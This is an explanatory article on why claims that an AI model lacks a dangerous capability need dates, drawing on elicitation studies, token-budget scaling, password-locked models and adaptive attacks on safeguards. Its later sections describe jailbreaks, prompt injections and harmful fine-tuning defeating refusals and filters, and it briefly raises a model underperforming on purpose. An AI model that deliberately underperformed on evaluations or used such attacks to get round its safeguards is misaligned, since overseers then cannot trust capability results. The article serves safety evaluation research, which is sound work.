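# Dating claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

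## What a claim that a model lacks a capability says

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or designing a pathogen. Many of these tests lead to a claim that the model cannot do the task, or cannot do it well enough to matter. Companies base release decisions on these claims, and regulators read them. The evidence is mostly that some people tried for a while to get the model to do the task, using the methods they had, and failed. Someone with a later method may succeed on the same model, so each claim needs a date.

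### The terms

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests how well a model performs, or helps a person perform, a task relevant to serious harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, report that a restricted preview of an Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Other evaluations measure what people achieve with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an evaluation in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

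*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do. Asking one question and recording the answer involves very little elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists stronger techniques: prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and using a scaffold, a program that leads the model through repeated rounds of work. Testers can also train the model further on the task (fine-tuning).

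An *absence claim* is a claim that a model cannot do a stated dangerous thing, or cannot do it above a stated level. In one example, published with the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls the threshold for this capability CB-2.

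A developer can make such a claim as part of a *safety case*. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define this as a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. "The model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack" would be a claim, the test results would be the evidence, and the argument would explain why a model that fails those tests could not carry out the attack in the real world. When the whole case rests on the model being too weak to do harm, specialists call this an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer argues that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to, and supports this by showing that the system stays below a series of capability "red lines".

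### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Take one fixed model and one task. Let s(e) be the score that the model reaches when testers use elicitation method e within a given budget. Let E_t be the set of methods that testers have tried by date t, and E the set of all methods that could work on this model within that budget, including those that nobody has invented yet. Since E_t is a part of E,

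max { s(e) : e ∈ E_t } ≤ max { s(e) : e ∈ E }

An evaluation measures the performance that testers get from a model, which cannot exceed the model's actual capability. If the measured performance reaches the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, the model has the dangerous capability. If it falls short, the model's actual capability may still reach that level. The testers have established only that the methods they used, with the budget they had, did not produce dangerous performance on the date of the test.

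Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations in general can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability optimally. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this point a commonplace. Even if a model's parameters stay the same, its best known score can rise over time but never fall, because the set of tried methods only grows.

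The same is true of any test. No engineer has loaded a bridge in every possible way, and people still drive over it. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a traditional safety case concerns a system designed to a specification from well-understood components, so the engineer can work through the ways it might fail. Developers train an AI model on a simple objective and discover its capabilities afterwards. They have no design document from which to list the methods that might bring out a capability, so they have to rely almost entirely on the record of past attempts.

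The inequality also depends on the assumption that the model tries. A model might underperform on purpose, and Mahran argues that a safety case based only on behavioural tests must assume that it does not.

### The claim in full

In its short form, "the model cannot do X", an absence claim leaves out most of what would let a reader check it. Written out, it has two parts:

> Testers using methods E_t, with a budget of at most b for each of n attempts, did not get model version M to reach level L on task T by date t. Actor A cannot use better methods or a larger budget to cause the harm that T stands for.

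The part before the semicolon records an experiment, and the rest is a judgement about other people and about how well a test resembles the world.

The *model version* matters because developers release the same model in several forms. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards. The more restricted form may fail a test because it refused the task. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, therefore asks them to give evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures.

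The *task* is nearly always a substitute for the real harm, since nobody tests a model by having it attack a real hospital. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) starts with a risk model, which describes how harm would come about, then moves to a "proxy task" that testers can run, and then to the evaluation. For a scenario in which an attacker finds and exploits software flaws, it separates discovery tasks from exploitation tasks. If a proxy is too narrow, a model's failure at it may mean little, because an attacker in an open setting may take a route that the test excluded.

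A description of the *methods* should at least list the techniques used, since the program around a model can matter as much as the model. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which pass rates on one set of 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% with the same model. The *budget* covers computation, usually measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the number of attempts, and the hours of human work. Developers report some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions cyber tests with flexible token limits, and tests on weapons of mass destruction that count a success if any of five attempts works.

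The claim also depends on the *actor* who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A model that is useless to an amateur may therefore be useful to a state laboratory. The Code requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario they are assessing. It gives no numbers for those abilities, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe one class of attacker precisely, as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

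The CB-2 claim about Mythos 5.1 fits this form better than many do. It names a version, an actor and a harm, and it has a date. Its methods and level are less well specified. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees on the public evidence that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but finds that the decision relies too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few human experts and that one of the automated tests may suffer from poor elicitation. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Anthropic's similar decision for Mythos 5.2, complains that readers cannot tell what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without a stated L, a later reader cannot tell whether a better result would overturn the claim.

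### What repetition can establish

Part of the uncertainty in a failed test is ordinary chance, which statistics handles well. Suppose testers run the same attack 300 times, independently, and it never works. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the probability of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0099. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 straight failures would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the upper bound after n attempts without a success is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

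Small tests are much more likely to miss a capability. If a model's true success rate on the 32-step network attack is three in ten, it would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, and a tester who stopped there would report that it lacks the capability. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a similar case, though it involves accidental damage by AI agents rather than a dangerous skill. A leading model caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task and completed it properly in the other 27. The exact confidence interval for the damage rate was 5.3% to 32.8%. An auditor who looked at only one run would most likely have seen no damage.

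Even the 1% bound can leave a substantial risk if an attacker can make many attempts and tell when one has worked. At a true rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This is one reason to report how many attempts the attacker could make alongside how many the testers made.

More importantly, the rule of three covers only attempts of the same kind. The 300 failures come from one distribution, which depends on the model, prompt, scaffold and budget. If the scaffold changes, new attempts come from a different distribution, and the old failures put no bound on their success rate. If ten methods are each tried 30 times and every attempt fails, the bound is about 10% for each method, but there is still no bound for an eleventh. A larger sample reduces only statistical uncertainty, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists separately from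 proper elicitation among the things an assessment should get right.

### A stand-in adversary, and testing again

No one can try every method, so a developer who wants an upper bound has to narrow the set of methods it covers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains how. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an *upper* bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk. The bound applies to particular models in a particular deployment, so it needs to cover only what the people in that deployment could do. It therefore does not flatly contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who grant much the same for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit.

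The argument relies on a stand-in for the untrusted user, which Redwood calls a "bounding adversary". The developer pays a group, called a red team, to play the attacker, and argues that the team is at least as dangerous as the user it replaces. In Redwood's example, the team has 100 full-time contractors and the adversaries are lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely pool of such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get the model to do the dangerous thing, the terrorists presumably cannot either. In terms of the formula, the developer now makes a claim only about the methods within reach of actor A, and not about E.

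Whether evaluators can match an attacker's labour and skill depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but doubt that they can match a state, whose abilities are in any case secret. Access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune can give evaluators an edge, but only while the model's parameters stay secure. If the parameters leak or the developer publishes them, attackers have nearly the same advantages. Comparing labour and skill also seems less informative for a capability that depends on a single clever idea, since a hundred competent people can all miss it.

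The other difficulty is that outside researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods, and Redwood concedes that a developer probably cannot build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. It proposes that the developer forecast improvements, treat the deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions do not change, and repeat the evaluation as methods advance. The red team can read the same papers as the terrorists, so it stays ahead of them from one round to the next. This works only if the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can restrict it if a new round of tests goes badly. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, a later test can reveal the problem, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

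*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) includes both devices as premises in its standard inability argument. Besides showing that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, the developer must show that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding harmful strategies, and that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during the deployment window. Test results alone cannot establish either premise, and the second applies only until the deployment window closes.

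Statistical agencies and other data publishers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Before publishing records about people, or tables computed from them, an agency had to judge whether an outsider could work out facts about an individual. It removed names, blurred or withheld some values, and checked the result against the attacks it knew. When it certified a release as safe, it was also making an absence claim that depended on an unstated set of methods and an unstated date. Outsiders later broke releases that had passed such checks, using new techniques and new auxiliary information, meaning facts from other sources that the agency had not considered or that did not yet exist when it published. Like the developer of an open-weight model, an agency could test again but could not take the data back.

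## How much more is found in the same model when testing improves

Researchers can measure part of what a test misses by keeping the model fixed and improving the test. The simplest improvement is to let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Security Institute (AISI) study that did this with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The same models scored about 12 points higher on average on two benchmarks, while scores on others barely changed.

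### Larger budgets

The main experiment tested six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, FrontierMath for expert-level mathematics, HealthBench for medicine, and Humanity's Last Exam for expert questions across many subjects. All six ran in the same plain scaffold, a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, the team reused AISI's earlier results on a partly different set of ten models.

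The team set much looser limits on the models than most published tests do. One attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary, so that the record still fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once. A model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt instead of one. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so their results are a lower bound on what a more determined team could get.

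The table gives the average gain between the largest budget in common use and the study's limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the benchmarks had very different starting budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens per attempt) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
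| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks almost exhausted in the fourth column but far from exhausted in the fifth. Its budget rose by little more than a third, so there was little chance of seeing a gain. The estimate is rough because the team converted TerminalBench's usual time limit into tokens. The two large gains are also uncertain because the spread around each is nearly as wide as the gain itself (±11.0 points for FrontierMath, ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam), and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks.

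On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it. The higher figure will often be the relevant one for misuse, because someone who attacks a computer usually finds out whether the attack worked and can have the model try again.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The figures differ because the blog post counts everything that models gained after the first million tokens, while the paper counts only what they gained beyond the upper end of the usual range. In published tests, that range runs from roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro therefore means that 16 million tokens were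 nearly enough in this scaffold, but a tester who stopped at 1 million would have missed a good deal.

Readers often cannot tell which of these situations they are in. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources that report results on these benchmarks. They found no token limit in 42 of the sources and no number of attempts per task in 34. An absence claim based on a source missing both figures would lack b and n.

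### What a plateau shows

A tester who wants to know whether a larger budget would have changed the result can check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. Let y(x) be the average score after x tokens, counting the best answer so far in each attempt. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the growth that remains at the budget cap as

g = [ y(cap) − y(cap/2) ] / log₁₀ 2

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts it into points per tenfold increase in budget. The team calls remaining growth weak when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

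By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at 50 million on a set of 71 short hacking exercises. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets.

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the test has certainly underestimated the model. A flat curve is harder to interpret, partly because the samples are small. Each model made 60 attempts at FrontierMath under each condition, so one more success in the second half of the budget would have added 1.7 points and pushed g above 5. A plateau there means only that no attempt happened to succeed late.

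Many attempts also ended long before the tokens ran out. To limit unproductive repetition, the team stopped an attempt when a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. When the models received no feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench attempt and 94% of FrontierMath attempts. Almost no HealthBench attempts can have come near 10 million tokens. The flat curve shows that the models began to repeat themselves, but not what they would have done in a scaffold that pushed them to try a different approach.

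A plateau also applies to only one way of spending the budget. When the team divided the same total among ten separate attempts, the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one answer above a fixed mark rose from 50% to 78%. The share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. Scores on FrontierMath rose by only 3 points, and some of the newest models did worse there with ten short attempts than with a single long one. These figures assume that someone can pick out the good answer among the ten. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak growth as a property of their test procedure and do not rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or tools.

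### Time horizons and the simulated network attack

Token budgets matter a great deal in cybersecurity, the domain here closest to an actual absence claim. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Before November 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. A budget cap that was reasonable for those models became misleading for newer ones within months.

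AISI summarises cyber ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the horizon for frontier models rises from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

For comparison, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the horizon at the smaller budget had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, new models would take about 13 months to raise the measured horizon from 2 to 14 hours (2.8 doublings), the same increase that came from giving an existing model twenty times the budget.

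The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a fitted curve that extends past the data. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Experts estimated the length of most tasks instead of timing them.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of long attempts, so a fixed cap understates their abilities more with each generation. AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for its trend line because it allows comparison with older models and because success rates without it are too high to estimate a horizon. The cap is sensible for tracking progress, but a result obtained under it would be poor evidence that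 a model lacks a capability.

Models need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI measured this on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The fewest tokens used in a successful attempt followed a power law in human working time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times the tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to include the ones that matter for serious harm.

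The clearest case is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Folkerts and colleagues described in March 2026. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million, the lowest budget AISI has used on it, would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that can finish. At 100 million tokens, three of the five models in the comparison by McFadyen and colleagues were still making more progress. Success on this test does not show that a model could attack a real company, because the simulated network is small and undefended and the attacker starts inside it.

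AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same Anthropic preview model, saved after further training. AISI reports that it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first checkpoint. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its parameters had changed, so the two checkpoints were not strictly the same model. But they shared a product name, and a claim that gave only that name would have seemed to cover both.

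Better testing has produced smaller gains in software engineering. METR (2026) tested whether its plain scaffolds had been limiting models' performance. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, two commercial scaffolds that the companies had tuned for their own models, and found no significant difference in time horizon. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat the plain scaffold 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. Raising the Opus 4.5 budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimate. This fits the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro and suggests that a careful test with a large budget can come close to the best result present methods can achieve. However, METR noted that its versions of the commercial scaffolds were still rough.

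### Better methods

Testers can find more in a model by changing their method as well as by giving an old method a larger budget. The method was the main concern a few years ago, when models could make little use of long attempts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected published results on techniques that improve a model after its initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Testers use largely the same techniques for elicitation.

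Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" converts each one into training computation. Suppose a new technique raises the score of a model trained with computation C, and matching that score without the technique would take a model trained with computation C′. The technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is then C′/C. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

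A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, with 6 billion parameters did better on mathematical word problems than a version with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The smaller model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the one most likely to be correct. The larger model had been fine-tuned on the same problems but gave only one answer to each.

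The individual estimates are weak. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who propose a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. A high ratio can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a given benchmark. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, the calculated gain was 1.2 million, which is too high to take literally. How the gains add up when testers combine techniques is also unclear. Developers now apply many of these techniques themselves before release, so the same exercise on a 2026 model might find less left to gain. The broader point, that a cheap technique from outside can improve performance on one task as much as a much larger training run would, has held up better. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat measured dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and leave a safety buffer.

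Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high later training can raise a model's scores, given the computation used in its initial training, and whether that ceiling changes over time. They used scores of several thousand open-weight models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training computation, placed so that 98% of the models fall below it. They then checked whether the curve from one period still held for models from the next.

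The ceiling held well on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. It kept rising on hard mathematics problems and moved less on a test of following instructions. The original models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that later training adds less to what a model knows than to what it can do with that knowledge. If so, a claim that a model lacks some body of facts may last longer than a claim that it cannot carry out a long piece of reasoning. The AISI results only partly support this. Scores on HealthBench hardly changed, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which also tests expert knowledge, rose by 12 points.

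The study is good evidence that ceilings do not rise everywhere at once. It is weaker evidence for any particular claim that a model lacks a capability, because the curve leaves out the top 2% of models by design. A deviation of 2 points can mean that 4% of new models exceed the curve instead of 2%, and someone looking for a dangerous capability will want the best model available. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling for models with the same training computation. They would see this only after too many new models had landed above the old curve.

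### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided the ambiguity of a failed test by building models they knew had the capability. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

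On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good worked solution was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. After fine-tuning on one part of a locked subject, the model usually performed well on the rest too, sometimes even when the researchers had locked the parts with different passwords.

The method did worse when the team used a weaker model's solutions, which were often wrong. Performance then stayed well below the hidden level, however many examples they supplied. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. For finding flaws in code, even good examples did not bring performance up to the hidden level, probably because the model could not imitate them closely.

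They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This needs a way to recognise success but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, where the locked model still got some answers right. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject and so rarely produced a correct solution. It failed completely on a model they had locked into producing random text.

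A negative result after fine-tuning is most informative when testers had good examples of the dangerous task or the model already succeeded occasionally, and least informative for tasks that nobody has demonstrated. This makes claims such as Anthropic's about novel chemical and biological weapons harder to support, because testers have no worked solutions for a weapon that does not exist yet.

Real hidden capabilities may be harder to find than these. The researchers had trained their models to be good at each task before locking them, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, recovery still worked but took two to four times as many examples. The team did not study models whose developer actively resists fine-tuning. Training meant to remove a capability altogether raises a separate problem, since nobody then knows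 for certain whether the capability is still there.

The experiments also depend on a distinction between finding a capability and adding one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a whole French-English dictionary supplies the skill itself. This distinction matters for studying what a model has learned, but much less for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an attacker who adds the missing part can do the same harm as one who finds it already there.

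### Effort, price and new methods

The evidence so far mixes several reasons why a claim can fail later. Let S(E, b) be the best score that any method in the set E reaches when an attempt may use b tokens. An absence claim made on date t rests on S(E_t, b) having been below the dangerous level L. If an attacker spends m dollars on an attempt and a token costs p dollars, the attempt can use b = m/p tokens. The attacker's score can rise because m rises, p falls, or somebody adds a method to E_t.

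When *more effort* with known methods reveals a capability, the original claim has hardly aged, because the developer could have found the same result on the day of the test. AISI reports that an attempt in its cyber tests with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost anyone could therefore have afforded to raise the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, although the cost adds up for an evaluator who runs many tasks several times each.

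The effect of *cheaper computation* depends on whether known methods can reach L. In a note on how to measure ability, METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches at high spending from the least spending needed to reach a fixed score. If a model can reach L with x tokens at a price of p per token, the dangerous result costs p·x, which falls in proportion to p. If no budget reaches L with known methods, x is infinite and cheaper tokens make no difference. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software from scratch. At the rate of AISI's most expensive attempts, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and half that if prices halved. Token prices can be tracked, so this kind of ageing is the easiest to build into an end date.

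New methods are then the only way to reach L, and the score curve from an old method is little help in predicting them. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), for example, studied AI agents whose job was to train other models. On a set of hard competition problems, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which is within the noise. The agents spent the tokens refining their initial strategy instead of switching to a better one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise found that performance levelled off with more tokens for models from every period it examined. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the computation can match a larger one if it gets about 25 times the inference budget, though the rate varies between tasks.

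More effort and a new method are not always easy to tell apart. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr recalls testing models from the time of o1-preview, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, on open-ended machine-learning research. The staff expected scores to level off soon. Scores usually did level off within a single long attempt, but when the staff ran more separate attempts and kept the best result, the score kept rising for as long as they collected data. A small program that restarts the model and keeps the best answer would produce the same continued gains. Whether that program counts as a new method or more effort is largely a matter of taste, but testers who didn't use one would see a plateau.

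Old models have gained from later methods. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 scaffold that let GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a coding benchmark, at about 80 times the usual inference cost. This still falls short of a case in which a model was tested and judged to lack a dangerous capability, then found years later, with the same parameters, to have had it. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a systematic check by scoring about 2,400 further open-weight models from April 2024 to March 2026, some of them new versions of base models already in the older data. On most benchmarks, even the best of the 2,400 stayed below the ceiling fitted to the older models, and the main exceptions were in mathematics. The check used ordinary benchmarks and one fixed scoring procedure, so it covers later training but not the larger budgets and better scaffolds that improved results in AISI's cyber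 tests.

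## Removed capabilities and safeguards under later attacks

Developers can change a model or add safeguards around it so that a dangerous capability is weaker or does not appear. A claim that the model lacks the capability then depends on how well these measures withstand attempts to undo them. Attackers have an advantage because they start after the developer has finished.

### Never learned, unlearned or withheld

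When a developer says a model cannot help with a dangerous task, the model may never have learned how, because the developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. Or the developer may have tried to remove the knowledge through further training, which researchers call *unlearning*. The model may also still have the capability, but the developer trained it to refuse or added a filter that blocks certain requests and answers.

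To reach a withheld capability, an attacker only has to get past the refusal or the filter. After unlearning, the attacker has to restore the knowledge, usually by changing the model's parameters. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it or supply the missing information with each request.

A test score alone often does not show which case applies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On one set of questions about biological threats, the release version scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

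Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results with and without safeguards. A model that lacks the capability even without safeguards stays safe if they fail. One that has the capability but reliably refuses may be fit for a service the developer controls, but not for publication as an open-weight model. Both results are only lower bounds on what the model can do. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that few covered both. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on, and Anthropic had reported results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from a version that rarely refused.

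### Refusals and filters

The record of broken safeguards goes back to image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a classifier give the wrong label, such as a photograph with tiny alterations. Researchers published many defences at leading conferences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trace this record through work by Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others.

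Researchers concluded from this experience that a test of a defence is convincing only if it includes *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind and without an artificial limit on computation. A fixed collection of old attacks is a poor substitute, partly because developers often build the defence around those same attacks and so test it where it is strongest. Training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered images failed in this way. Training them on new attacks, optimised against the classifier as it learned, made them robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

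Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot the rule when they turned to language models. They tested 12 recent defences against two threats. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email, to redirect the model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

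| Type of defence | Number tested | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter model | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

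One model trained on known attacks had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. One hidden check failed 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

The team used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack looked most promising for each defence, so the results don't rank the defences. Most of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, and those results are weak evidence of whether a model will reveal dangerous knowledge. But the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%.

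Nasr and colleagues found that people were the best attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition. On the scenarios where the team compared them with an automated search, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. Against image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had beaten human attackers. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks can therefore miss attacks that a skilled person would find. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test that fails to break a defence never proves the defence robust. The same limit applies to a test that fails to elicit a capability.

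Newer defences for AI agents limit what the agent can do from outside the model, instead of relying on the model to resist attacks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), developers were still testing these defences mainly against fixed attacks chosen before the defences existed.

Filters offer little protection for an open-weight model because anyone who has the model can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals are part of the model itself, but further training can remove them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted an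 attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Attacks that met this condition pushed every model above 0.74.

Training for longer can be enough to overcome a safeguard. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumed an attacker with limited means, such as a short training run. They tested six of the defences on four models at three training speeds, changing the attack only by letting it continue. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. One defence still kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, which makes the result less useful to an attacker.

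Testing a safeguard with too few rounds of an attack has the same problem as testing a capability with too small a token budget. Zloczower and colleagues recall earlier advice to check that doubling an attack's budget no longer helps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000.

### Unlearning

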